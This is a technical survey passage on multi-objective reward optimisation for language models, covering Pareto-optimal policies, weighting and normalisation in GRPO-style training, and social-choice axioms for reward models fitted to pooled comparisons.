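There can be good reasons to avoid randomising. Roijers and colleagues give the example of medical treatment, where tossing a coin may be inappropriate. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, adds that a randomised policy leaves part of the decision to chance, which is hard to explain to practitioners. A developer might likewise prefer an assistant that always gives the partial answer to one that helps half the people who make the same request and refuses the rest, even though the partial answer has lower average helpfulness and harmlessness. That developer cares about something the two averages leave out, and could express it by applying a utility function to each response before averaging.

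### Models with limited capacity

Real networks cannot represent every distribution over responses. A small network might learn to answer fully, to refuse or to compromise, but not to mix full answers and refusals in the right proportions. The attainable set of a single network can therefore be non-convex, even though the network samples its responses at random.

If the developer can deploy several networks and choose one at random for each conversation, the dents in the Pareto front disappear. Roijers and colleagues show that mixtures of policies found by weighted sums can produce the whole front. The policies in a mixture must be neighbours on the front, because other mixtures can be dominated. For example, when the partial answer that scores 0.6 is available, it strictly dominates an even mixture of full answers and refusals. Roijers and colleagues conclude that a full search for the Pareto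 front is necessary only when developers want several policies to choose from, allow only deterministic policies, and cannot assume that a weighted sum captures their priorities.

If each set of weights needs its own network, the number of networks to train grows quickly with the number of criteria. With weights in steps of 0.1, two criteria give 11 combinations and ten give 92,378. In *Panacea*, Zhong, Ma and colleagues (2024) instead train one model that takes the weights as an input. They freeze the original network and add a small trainable adjustment to its parameter matrices. Each adjustment is a product of three matrices, and the middle one contains a short list of numbers that set the strength of each component of the adjustment. Some of these numbers are learned, and the rest are the user's weights multiplied by a learned factor. During training, they draw weights at random and optimise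 the model for them, so a user can later change the weights without retraining.

Zhong and colleagues prove that this method recovers the entire Pareto front with weighted sums under two assumptions. The model must be able to reach the maximum for every set of weights, and the available policies must include every possible probability distribution over responses. The second assumption makes the attainable set convex, so it rules out the dents that a limited network might have. It is doubtful that a small adjustment to a frozen network can easily satisfy both assumptions, as Zhong and colleagues claim. Even a standard adjustment of this general type has only about 20 million parameters when applied to a model with 7 billion.

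Their experiments, with up to ten criteria, produced convex fronts, as the theorem predicts. But where training maximised weighted sums, this is weak evidence that the networks' attainable sets had no dents. Exact maximisers of weighted sums can never lie in a dent, so a plot of them looks convex whatever the shape of the attainable set.

### Choosing weights to get a particular policy

Even when every admissible policy has weights that make it optimal, those weights may not help a developer choose one. Qiu and colleagues give an example with two actions that score (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2). The two scores of any mixture add up to 1, so with equal weights all the mixtures tie. With any other weights, one of the two pure actions scores highest. A developer who wants (0.5, 0.5) has to set exactly equal weights, and even then the optimiser may return any point on the line between the two actions'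 scores. Qiu and colleagues prefer Tchebycheff scalarisation, which minimises the largest weighted shortfall from the best attainable score on each criterion. With this method, different weights select different points on a flat stretch of the Pareto frontier.

At a corner of the front, many weights select the same policy. With the full answer, the refusal and the partial answer that scores 0.6, a developer could do ten training runs, with weights on helpfulness from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.1. The runs would yield only three different policies, because four of the weights select the refusal, two select the partial answer and four select the full answer.

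A KL penalty turns these jumps into smooth changes. Suppose the only responses are the full answer and the refusal, the reference model gives each half the time, and $\beta = 0.1$. The probability of a full answer at the penalised optimum is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(2w-1)/\beta}}$$

Every probability strictly between 0 and 1 now has its own $w$, although some of those values lie outside the usual range from 0 to 1. But evenly spaced weights give very unevenly spaced policies:

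| Weight on helpfulness | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a full answer | 0.000 | 0.007 | 0.500 | 0.993 | 1.000 |

To get probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75, the developer would need weights of about 0.445 and 0.555. With a large penalty of $\beta = 1$, the probability of a full answer only ranges from 0.269 to 0.731 as the weight goes from 0 to 1. Always giving the full answer is still undominated on helpfulness and harmlessness, but no weight in this range selects it.

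In *SURF*, Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026) analyse this uneven spacing for two criteria. They subtract the KL penalty from the score on each criterion and show that, under standard conditions, each set of weights then has exactly one solution and varying the weights reaches every point on the front. This front is defined by the *penalised* scores, so a policy can be undominated on the plain scores even though no weights select it.

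They then calculate how fast the solution moves along the front as the weight changes. For a single prompt, the speed is proportional to the variance of the difference between the two rewards over the policy's own responses, and it also grows as $\beta$ shrinks. The policy therefore moves quickly while its probability is split between responses that favour different criteria, and slowly once nearly all of it is on one response. Their method, SURF, trains policies for a set of weights, measures the gaps between neighbouring value vectors, and adjusts the weights so that the next round's policies are more evenly spaced.

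Jiang and colleagues tested SURF on a language model with half a billion parameters that summarised Reddit posts, using separate rewards for summary quality and factual faithfulness. The largest gap between neighbouring policies was 5.9 times the smallest with evenly spaced weights and 2.9 times with SURF. The SURF figure is very uncertain, since its standard deviation across batches of 64 prompts was 5.35. A steadier measure, the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their mean, fell from 0.65 to 0.30 with SURF.

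Evenly spaced policies can still be dominated. In Deep Sea Treasure, a small benchmark that trades the value of treasure against travel time, Jiang and colleagues also tried averaging the parameters of networks that were each trained for a single objective. The resulting policies were almost perfectly spaced but fell short of the Pareto front. Choosing between two policies at random gives a value vector on the line between theirs, but averaging their parameters need not.

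## What happens when the weights change from prompt to prompt?

If training trades helpfulness against harmlessness at different rates on different prompts, the resulting policy can be strictly dominated, even when every weight is positive and the optimisation is exact. Suppose two prompts are equally common and each allows two responses. The weights are listed with helpfulness first:

| Prompt | Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Weights | Weighted score |
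|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Full answer | 2 | 0 | 1 and 3 | 2 |
| First | Cautious answer | 0 | 1 | 1 and 3 | 3 |
| Second | Full answer | 1 | 0 | 3 and 1 | 3 |
| Second | Cautious answer | 0 | 2 | 3 and 1 | 2 |

With these weights, the assistant answers the first prompt cautiously and the second fully, so it averages 0.5 on each criterion. With equal weights, it would answer the first fully and the second cautiously, and average 1 on each.

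On either prompt alone, neither response dominates the other, so someone checking one prompt at a time would find no mistake. But on the first prompt the assistant gives up 2 points of helpfulness to gain 1 of harmlessness, and on the second it gives up 2 points of harmlessness to gain 1 of helpfulness. Reversing both choices would raise total helpfulness and total harmlessness by 1 point each.

### A single rate of exchange

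The guarantee for fixed weights fails here because the ratio between the weights differs from one prompt to the other. The weights can vary as long as their ratio stays the same. For example, multiplying both weights on a prompt by 10 does not change which response is best there. But for a model with limited capacity, this scaling has the same effect as making that prompt ten times as common in training, so the policy may be dominated on the real mix of prompts.

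If policies can randomise and can combine any response to one prompt with any response to another, a policy is weakly admissible exactly when a single set of weights could justify its choices on every prompt. In the example, harmlessness must count at least twice as much as helpfulness to justify the cautious answer on the first prompt, and at most half as much to justify the full answer on the second, so no single set of weights justifies both. But small variations in the ratio often cause no problem. If helpfulness and harmlessness had weights of 1 and 3 on the first prompt and 2 and 5 on the second, the assistant would answer both cautiously, just as it would with 1 and 3 throughout.

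A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi leads to the same requirement. It assumes that the preferences of each person and of the group obey the standard axioms of expected utility, and that the group is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are. The group's value must then be a weighted sum of its members' values, plus a constant. Pitis (2023) notes in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* that these weights must be the same in every state and for every policy.

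### When a developer should vary the weights

A developer has good reason to vary the weights if the same score means different things on different prompts. A classifier might deduct one point both for a crude joke and for working instructions to make a poison. Giving harmlessness more weight on questions about poisons then corrects the scores. Giving criterion $i$ the weight $w_i s_i(x)$ on prompt $x$ is the same as multiplying its scores on that prompt by $s_i(x)$ and then applying the fixed weight $w_i$. The resulting policy is admissible on the corrected scores.

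This can reverse the conclusion of the example. If the weights in the table are corrections of this kind, the cautious answer to the first prompt should score 3 on harmlessness and the full answer to the second should score 3 on helpfulness. The policy that averaged 0.5 on both criteria now averages 1.5, while the other policy still averages 1. Whether varying weights waste anything therefore depends on whether the developer believes the original scores or the corrected ones.

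The developer may also be serving two customers with different priorities, and each sends one of the two prompts. Each customer then gets the response they prefer under their own weights. Switching to the policy with the better averages would make both worse off, because neither cares about an average that includes the other's prompts.

If neither reason applies, varying the weights risks a loss on both criteria. Some training rules vary them implicitly, including non-linear scoring of single responses and the rule in Meta's Llama 2 that switches between a safety score and a helpfulness score.

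### Normalisation in GRPO

Training algorithms can also vary the weights as a side effect. In group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, the model writes a group of responses to each prompt, and training makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely. The strength of the push on response $j$, called its advantage, is

$$A_j = \frac{R_j - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}, \qquad R_j = \sum_i w_i r_{i,j}$$

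where $r_{i,j}$ is its score on criterion $i$, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. Dividing the sum by its spread rescales all the weights on a prompt by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same.

The division changes how much each prompt counts. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that GRPO's expected update therefore generally differs from the gradient of the original objective. For a reward that is either 0 or 1, *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) shows that the division multiplies a prompt's weight by $1/\sqrt{\eta(1-\eta)}$, where $\eta$ is the share of successful responses. This factor is 2 when half succeed and about 4.6 when 5% or 95% do. As with the weights multiplied by 10, the change matters mainly when the model cannot do its best on every prompt.

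Two newer methods normalise each reward separately before adding. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) call theirs *MO-GRPO*, and Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), mostly at the chip company NVIDIA, call theirs *GDPO*. In both, the advantage is essentially

$$A_j = \sum_i w_i\, \frac{r_{i,j} - \text{mean}(r_i)}{\text{std}(r_i)}$$

MO-GRPO sets all the weights to 1. GDPO also rescales the total across the batch, which affects all criteria alike.

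The ratio of the weights changes between prompts under GDPO. In *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026) prove that, if the means and spreads are treated as constants, GDPO follows the gradient of a sum in which reward $i$ has weight $w_i/\sigma_i(x)$ on prompt $x$, where $\sigma_i(x)$ is the spread of that reward across responses to $x$. If all the responses to a prompt are about equally harmless, small differences in harmlessness therefore get a large weight.

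In the two-prompt example, separate normalisation with equal weights gives no training signal. On each prompt, one response is better on helpfulness and the other on harmlessness. Dividing by the spread makes the two gaps equal, even though one was twice the other, so they cancel. A policy that starts by choosing at random keeps doing so and averages 0.75 on both criteria. Summing the rewards before normalising would lead it to the policy that averages 1 on both.

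*BalCapRL* (2026), which presents a method for training models to caption images, treats the changing weights as a benefit. It shows that when each reward is normalised separately, responses with the same weighted sum can receive different advantages, and it describes this as keeping information about trade-offs. But if the developer means the weights literally, those responses are equally good, and training should not favour either.

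How much the ratio changes depends on the type of reward and the number of responses per prompt. Olaleye and colleagues note that with yes-or-no rewards and four responses, the spread is either 0.50 or 0.58 unless all the responses score the same, so the ratio barely changes. With 16 responses, the spread ranges from 0.25 to 0.52, so the ratio can double or halve. It can change much more when rewards are on a continuous scale.

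### What separate normalisation gains

Liu and colleagues had a different concern about summing rewards before normalizing them. If two responses have total rewards of 0 and 1, GRPO gives them advantages of about −0.71 and 0.71. It gives the same advantages if the totals are 0 and 2, so a response gets no more reinforcement for satisfying two criteria than for satisfying one. With GDPO, the advantages are twice as large in the second case.

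They first tested this on tool calling, where a model must call the right software functions in the right format. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, five times per method, and averaged the results:

| Model | Method | Accuracy (%) | Correct format (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | GRPO | 30.2 | 76.3 |
| 1.5 billion | GRPO without dividing by the spread | 29.3 | 0 |
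| 1.5 billion | GDPO | 32.8 | 80.7 |
| 3 billion | GRPO | 39.2 | 81.6 |
| 3 billion | GDPO | 40.9 | 82.2 |

At both sizes, the GDPO models dominate the others on these two measures. This is consistent with the theorem about fixed weights, because the theorem covers exact maximisers and these runs stopped after 100 steps. A larger fixed weight on format might also have closed some of the gap, since the accuracy reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1.

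Differences in reward scale cannot explain the results in mathematics, because the reward for a correct answer and the reward for staying within 4,000 tokens were both either 0 or 1. On problems from the AIME competition, a model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 29.4% accuracy with GDPO and exceeded the limit in 6.5% of its responses, compared with 23.1% and 10.8% with GRPO. On the easier MATH benchmark, a model with 7 billion parameters was slightly more accurate with GRPO (94.1% against 93.9%) but exceeded the limit more often (0.5% against 0.1%), so neither method dominates. Liu and colleagues also found that cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often responses exceeded the limit, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect.

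Ichihara and colleagues were concerned that a reward with a large spread drowns out the others. If two uncorrelated rewards have spreads of 5 and 1, the summed advantage has a correlation of 0.98 with the first and 0.20 with the second. Normalising them separately makes both correlations 0.71. They trained models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one automatic score for accuracy and one for readability, and asked GPT-4o-mini to compare the results with the untrained model's. These are the figures for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters:

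| Training | Accuracy | Readability | Preferred to untrained model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.67 | – |
| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6 |
| MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8 |

The GRPO model had learned to reply in English, which scored highly on the readability measure for Japanese. Neither trained model dominates the other on the two training scores. GRPO's result was bad because the readability measure was flawed and had too much influence, and neither problem is related to dominance. In a similar test with Chinese, a penalty for replying in another language cut GRPO's share of non-Chinese outputs from 68.7% to 1.2%. GPT-4o-mini then chose GRPO's translations over the untrained model's 71.5% of the time, close to MO-GRPO's 74.0%.

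When two rewards conflict, normalising them separately can leave a model's scores almost unchanged, as we would expect from the two-prompt example. Ichihara and colleagues trained the same Llama model on general instructions, using a reward model that favours long responses and a second reward for matching a reference length. MO-GRPO raised the reward model's score from 5.26 to 5.28 and left the length score at 0.42, while GRPO raised the first to 5.56 and lowered the second to 0.37. Ichihara and colleagues think staying close to the original model is the right outcome here, but whether it is depends on how much each reward matters.

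### Rescaling every prompt alike

Developers can correct mismatched scales without changing the rewards' relative weights from prompt to prompt. Ichihara and colleagues tried this by estimating each reward's mean and spread once, on older translation data, and then keeping them fixed. Like MO-GRPO, the fixed scales prevented the model from exploiting the readability score, and they performed only slightly worse. Ichihara and colleagues concluded that the benefit came from a reasonable scale rather than from normalisation within each group. *Two is better than one* (2026) also attributes the poor results of summing the rewards first to mismatched scales, because one of its two rewards dominated the gradient by roughly a factor of ten.

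Fixed scales have drawbacks too. Ichihara and colleagues warn that they may make training unstable when the spread differs between kinds of text. For their Llama model, the spread of readability across texts was 2.4 times that of accuracy for social media posts and 3.4 times for speech. The developer has to decide whether a point of readability is worth the same in both kinds of text, and if it is, the scales should stay fixed.

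An intermediate option is to divide each reward by its spread across the whole batch. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) describes this batch-wide scaling for a single reward. With several rewards, the scaling keeps the ratio of the weights the same for all prompts in a batch, though the ratio can change from one batch to the next.

Olaleye and colleagues also normalise by batch, but they then remove the correlation between rewards before adding them. This can make a weight negative. With weights of 1 and 0.3, the second weight becomes negative once the correlation exceeds 0.55. In a mathematics test, the correlation between correctness and format was about 0.98, which changed the weights to 2.94 for correctness and −2.01 for format. The format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13 during training.

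### Weights that change during training

Weights can also change over time while staying the same for all prompts at any given moment. *What to Edit Next* (2026), which trains a system to suggest image edits, normalises five rewards separately on each prompt and adjusts two of the weights after each batch. The adjustment over time is less of a concern than the per-prompt normalisation, because dominance depends only on the final policy. If that policy maximises a weighted sum with some fixed positive weights, it is admissible whatever weights training used earlier.

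In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested two ways of adjusting rewards during training. They trained the model Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems, with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity.

Lu and colleagues' first method multiplies the whole reward by a factor between 0.5 and 2, which is larger when the latest version of the model extends the Pareto front found so far. This leaves the ratio of the weights unchanged. In standard GRPO the factor should cancel, because GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards, and the factor scales the rewards and their spread equally. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* notes this for a similar multiplier. In one GRPO comparison, accuracy nevertheless rose from 83.2% to 85.0% and average length fell from 701 to 619 tokens. Unless Lu and colleagues removed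 the division by the spread, such differences would have to come from chance.

The second method does change the ratio. At each step it raises the weight of a criterion whose gradient is large and points in the same direction as the others'. The weight on conciseness soon fell from a third to about 0.2, and most of the difference went to accuracy. The table compares the method with three sets of fixed weights under GRPO. Each figure is an average over all the undominated versions of the model saved during a run:

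| Weights | Accuracy (%) | Length (tokens) | Clarity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, favouring accuracy | 83.6 | 831 | 94.8 |
| Fixed, equal | 83.0 | 861 | 96.0 |
| Fixed, favouring conciseness and clarity | 83.5 | 842 | 95.0 |
| Adjusted during training | 83.6 | 650 | 98.0 |

With RLOO, another training algorithm, the fixed weights favouring conciseness and clarity gave higher accuracy than the adjusted weights (83.0% against 82.0%) but made responses longer and less clear.

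Lu and colleagues motivate their methods partly by the dents in the Pareto front that fixed weights cannot reach. Their results fit a simpler explanation they also give, that the model learns conciseness easily and then needs little further training on it. In that case, changing the weights helps the model get closer to the front in a limited number of steps. Other training settings also matter a great deal. With the fixed weights favouring accuracy, responses were 701 tokens long in the first method's experiments and 831 in the second's, which used a different learning-rate schedule and effectively no clipping (a limit on the size of updates).

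### People with different beliefs

Sometimes the weights must vary to avoid dominated policies. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) considers a machine that serves two people who disagree about what it will observe. The criteria here are each person's expected utility, calculated with that person's own beliefs.

In his example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values the whole cake at 30, half at 20 and no cake at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot gives Alice the whole cake when it looks red and Bob the whole cake when it looks green, each expects a value of $0.9 \times 30 = 27$.

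A robot that maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities after seeing the cake cannot follow this policy. The colour does not affect how much anybody enjoys the cake, so each way of dividing it has the same weighted sum whether the cake is red or green. If Alice's weight is between 1/3 and 2/3, the robot always halves the cake and each person expects 20, which the bet on the colour strictly dominates. If her weight is below 1/3 or above 2/3, one person always gets the whole cake, which is undominated but one-sided.

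Using different beliefs for each person's average changes the algebra of the weighted sum. Let $D_i(x)$ be the probability that person $i$ gives to observation $x$, and $V_i(x,\pi)$ the utility that they expect from policy $\pi$ once $x$ has occurred. Then

$$\sum_i w_i V_i(\pi) = \sum_x \sum_i w_i D_i(x)\, V_i(x,\pi)$$

The overall weights $w_i$ are fixed, but after observing $x$ the robot must use the weights $w_i D_i(x)$. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights, observing a red cake changes the ratio to 9 to 1 in Alice's favour. Giving her the whole cake then scores 27, halving it scores 20, and giving it all to Bob scores 3.

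Critch's theorem extends this to a sequence of observations and actions. A policy is Pareto optimal (here, weakly admissible) exactly when it maximizes a weighted sum that it updates as observations arrive. To update the sum, it multiplies each person's initial weight by the probability that their beliefs gave to everything observed so far. The person who predicts better therefore gains influence over the robot's goals as well as its forecasts. If both people have the same beliefs, the policy multiplies their weights by the same factor and the ratio between the weights stays fixed, as it should for an assistant whose criteria all use the same distribution of prompts.

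The result assumes that each person knows what the other believes and still disagrees. If Alice thought Bob knew something she did not, she would want to revise her beliefs before betting. Alice and Bob also cannot both be right about the colour, so it is debatable whether their agreement to bet shows that the bet is a good policy.

### Criteria with different discount rates

Pitis finds a related problem when criteria discount the future at different rates. His agent chooses each day between work and play. Play is worth 0.5 on the day, and each further day of delay halves its value. Work is worth 0.3 and loses only 10% of its value per day. With equal weights, the plans compare as follows:

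| Plan | Value of play | Value of work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The agent plays today and plans to work from tomorrow. But if it uses equal weights again the next day, it faces the same comparison and plays again. It ends up always playing. This outcome is undominated, because no other plan has as high a value of play, but it has the lowest total under the agent's own equal weights.

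Pitis proves that the problem is general. He requires the combined preferences to satisfy the axioms of expected utility, to be indifferent between options that are equally good on every criterion, and to be consistent over time, so that the choices preferred today for tomorrow are still preferred when tomorrow comes. If the combined preferences depend only on the current state, all the criteria must then have the same discount rate.

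The remedy is to multiply each weight by its criterion's discount factor after every step. This multiplication plays the same role as $D_i(x)$ in Critch's problem, and the agent only has to store one extra number per criterion. On the second day the weights are 0.5 on play and 0.9 on work. Working from then on scores $0.9 \times 3 = 2.70$, and playing once more before working scores $0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.9 \times 2.70 = 2.68$, so the agent keeps to its plan.

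The remedy lets the first day's preferences control all later ones. Pitis considers this a serious objection when preferences change or when later decisions belong to other people. He suggests blending the inherited weights with new ones at each step, so that early preferences gradually lose their influence.

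## Can a reward model learned from pooled comparisons prefer a response that is worse on every criterion?

Yes, a reward model can score a response above one that is better on every criterion, even if every comparison in the training data is accurate and the model fits them exactly. The guarantee for weighted sums does not prevent this because it assumes that the developer scores each criterion separately and adds the scores with positive weights. With pooled comparisons, the developer fits a single score to the comparison results, and that score may not be a positively weighted sum of the criteria.

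A reward model learned from pooled comparisons can violate the *unanimity axiom*, which requires it to rank response A above response B whenever every criterion or judge does. The axiom comes from social choice theory, the study of how groups combine their members' preferences, and every standard voting method satisfies it.

### Criteria as voters

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, introduce a model called *linear social choice*. It describes each response, together with its prompt, by a list of numbers $x$ called its features. In a language model, the features could be the network's internal representation of the text, known as an embedding. The reward model multiplies each feature by a fitted number and adds up the results:

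$$r_\theta(x) = \theta \cdot x = \theta_1 x_1 + \theta_2 x_2 + \dots$$

Each voter has a similar list of numbers and ranks the responses by the resulting score. The developer sees only how many voters prefer one response to the other in each pair, not the voters' scores.

The voters can be people or criteria. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) treat criteria such as helpfulness and low toxicity as the voters. They argue that the unanimity axiom matters more here, because a few criteria will agree on a pair of responses much more often than a large number of people will. They base the assumption that voters are linear on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that some high-level concepts correspond roughly to directions in a model's embeddings.

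To fit the reward, the developer chooses $\theta$ to minimise

$$L(\theta) = \sum_{a \neq b} n_{a \succ b}\; \ell\big(r_\theta(b) - r_\theta(a)\big)$$

where $n_{a \succ b}$ is the number of voters who prefer $a$ to $b$, and the loss $\ell$ is larger the further the reward puts $b$ ahead of $a$. Choosing $\ell(x) = \log(1+e^x)$ gives the Bradley–Terry fit.

A linear reward cannot produce every ranking. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, give the example of three responses described by a single feature, with values 0, 1 and 2. A linear reward either rises or falls as the feature increases, so it can produce only two of the six possible rankings. In an ordinary election, any ranking of the candidates is possible.

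### An example with four responses

Suppose that 70% of the judgements on each pair of responses are about helpfulness and 30% are about harmlessness, and that all pairs appear equally often in the data. The helpfulness voter is $(1,1)$, so helpfulness is the sum of the two features. The harmlessness voter is $(-1,0)$, so harmlessness is the negative of the first feature. Let $\varepsilon$ be a very small positive number.

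| Response | Features | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | $(2,\ 1)$ | 3 | −2 |
| $b$ | $(1,\ 1)$ | 2 | −1 |
| $c$ | $(0,\ 0)$ | 0 | 0 |
| $c'$ | $(-\varepsilon,\ 1.5\varepsilon)$ | $0.5\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon$ |

The two voters agree on only one pair, where they prefer $c'$ to $c$. On every other pair, the helpfulness voter wins 70% to 30%.

As $\varepsilon$ shrinks towards zero, $c'$ merges with $c$, which always scores 0. Apart from a constant, the loss becomes

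$$g(r_a - r_b) + 2g(r_a) + 2g(r_b), \qquad g(x) = 0.7\log(1+e^{-x}) + 0.3\log(1+e^{x})$$

The last two terms count double because $a$ and $b$ are each compared with both $c$ and $c'$. The function $g$ is smallest when $x = \log(7/3) \approx 0.85$, the lead at which the Bradley–Terry model predicts a 70% majority. But the three leads cannot all be 0.85, because the lead of $a$ over $c$ is the sum of the other two. The sum of the terms is smallest when $r_a = 1.08$ and $r_b = 0.64$.

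These two scores determine $\theta$. Since $r_a = 2\theta_1 + \theta_2$ and $r_b = \theta_1 + \theta_2$, the fitted vector is about $(0.44, 0.20)$. The score of $c'$ is then

$$-0.44\varepsilon + 0.20 \times 1.5\varepsilon \approx -0.14\varepsilon$$

So the reward model prefers $c$, even though $c'$ is better on both criteria and every direct comparison of the two favoured $c'$.

In terms of the criteria, the fitted reward is about 0.20 times helpfulness minus 0.24 times harmlessness. Harmlessness has a negative weight, although 30% of the judgements rewarded it, because the harmlessness voter ranks $a$, $b$ and $c$ in the reverse of the helpfulness voter's order. On those three responses, the pooled data look just like the judgements of a single helpfulness voter who makes a mistake 30% of the time.

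If the developer had both scores and added them with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the reward vector would be $(0.4, 0.7)$, and $c'$ would beat $c$ by $0.65\varepsilon$. The general rule follows from Farkas' lemma, a standard result about linear inequalities. If all the voters favour some directions in common, a linear reward respects every one of those directions exactly when it is a sum of the voters' vectors with non-negative weights that are not all zero. The pooled fit does not require the weights to be non-negative.

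### The theorem of Ge and colleagues

Changing the loss function does not solve the problem. Ge and colleagues prove that a linear fit can violate the unanimity axiom with any non-negative convex loss that never decreases, provided that a correct ranking can have a lower loss than a tie. A function is convex if its graph never rises above the straight line between two of its points. The theorem covers the Bradley–Terry loss and two common alternatives, the hinge and exponential losses. It also covers strictly convex losses that sometimes decrease.

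The proof starts with the responses $a$, $b$ and $c$ from the example and two groups of voters who rank them in opposite orders. It then adds a copy of each response. While the copies coincide with the originals, the loss is four times the loss for three responses plus a constant, so the best $\theta$ is the same. Moving the copies by a tiny amount barely changes the best $\theta$, so the copy of $c$ can be moved in a direction that both groups like but the fitted reward scores lower. Hollender and Kraiczy point out that one copy is enough, which reduces the number of responses from six to four.

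The published proof contains a small mistake, which Nasipuri and colleagues note can be corrected. Contrary to the proof, the voter $(1,1)$ does not prefer the copy of $c$ to the original, because the copy's second feature rises by less than its first feature falls. The example above avoids this problem because the second feature rises by 1.5 times as much as the first falls.

The same construction violates a second axiom, pairwise majority consistency. In the example, 70% of the judgements follow the ranking $a$, $b$, $c'$, $c$. A linear reward can produce this ranking, since the helpfulness voter is linear. The axiom requires the fit to return this majority ranking, but the fit reverses the last two responses. More judgements of the same kind would not help, because the theorem already assumes that the developer knows every voter's complete ranking.

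### When the reward model can give any score to any response

If the reward model is free to give each response any score, and the data contain every pair equally often, a Bradley–Terry fit does satisfy the unanimity axiom. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that it then ranks responses by their *Borda count*, named after an eighteenth-century voting method. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) reproduces the theorem with an explicit formula, where $p(a,c)$ is the share of voters who prefer $a$ to $c$:

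$$\text{Borda}(a) = \sum_{c \neq a} p(a,c)$$

The proof is short. At the best fit, raising or lowering one score slightly makes no difference to the loss, which means that

$$\sum_{c \neq a} \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(a)-r(c))}} = \sum_{c \neq a} p(a,c)$$

The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for $a$ if it is compared once with every other response, and the right side is the number of wins $a$ actually has. A response with a higher score has more predicted wins, so ranking by score gives the same order as ranking by actual wins.

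Borda count therefore satisfies unanimity. If every voter prefers $a$ to $b$, any voter who prefers $b$ to some third response also prefers $a$ to it. This means $a$ does at least as well as $b$ against every third response. Since $a$ also beats $b$ directly, its Borda count must be higher.

For the four responses in the example, the two kinds of fit give these results:

| Response | Borda count | Unrestricted score | Linear score |
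|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 2.1 | 1.74 | 1.08 |
| $b$ | 1.7 | 1.29 | 0.64 |
| $c'$ | 1.6 | 1.18 | $-0.14\varepsilon$ |
| $c$ | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

The unrestricted fit scores $c'$ more than one point above $c$, however small $\varepsilon$ is. A linear reward of moderate size can't do this, because it gives almost the same score to two responses with almost the same features.

That rigidity also makes a reward model useful. During policy optimisation, it has to score responses that nobody has compared, which it can do only if similar responses get similar scores. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that elections have a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model's possible outputs form a vast structured space. Ge and colleagues consider the Borda count impractical for RLHF for this reason.

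Unanimity can fail even with unrestricted scores if some pairs appear much more often than others. Suppose 50% of voters rank four responses $w, x, y, z$ from best to worst, 10% rank them $x, y, z, w$, and 40% rank them $z, w, x, y$. Everybody prefers $x$ to $y$. But if the data contain only comparisons of $x$ with $w$, $w$ with $z$, and $z$ with $y$, the Bradley–Terry fit puts $y$ about 2.6 points above $x$, because $x$ loses to $w$ 90% of the time, $w$ ties with $z$, and $y$ beats $z$ 60% of the time.

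The Borda count can also override a majority. If 60% of voters rank three responses $x, y, z$ and 40% rank them $y, z, x$, then $y$ has a count of 1.4 and $x$ has 1.2, although most voters prefer $x$ to each of the others. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result by Xiao and colleagues that the fit follows majorities if a single evaluator labels each comparison. Both results concern unrestricted scores, so the theorem still applies to the linear fit.

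### How disagreement limits the size of the reward

With a linear reward, even a tiny difference between two responses can produce a large difference in score if $\theta$ is large enough. If some $\theta$ ranked every comparison correctly, doubling it would reduce the loss on every pair, and repeated doubling would bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero. This is possible only if the reward ranks every pair correctly, including pairs of almost identical responses.

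Disagreement stops this growth. When voters disagree about $a$ and $b$, the loss contains one term that penalises putting $b$ ahead and another that penalises putting $a$ ahead, so a large lead in either direction increases the loss. In the example, multiplying the fitted $\theta$ by 10 would raise the total loss on the disputed pairs from 3.1 to 11.6. Hollender and Kraiczy observe that the disputed pairs effectively limit the length of $\theta$ when their differences span the whole feature space. They compare this limit to a budget.

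Because $\theta$ is limited in size, fitting some comparisons better can then mean fitting others worse, and comparisons between very different responses have the most influence. A change in $\theta$ can greatly alter the predicted result for $a$ and $c$, but the loss on $c$ and $c'$ stays close to $\log 2$, the loss for a predicted tie. Ranking $c$ and $c'$ wrongly adds only about $0.07\varepsilon$ to the loss, and ranking them correctly would require moving $\theta$ away from the best compromise on the disputed pairs.

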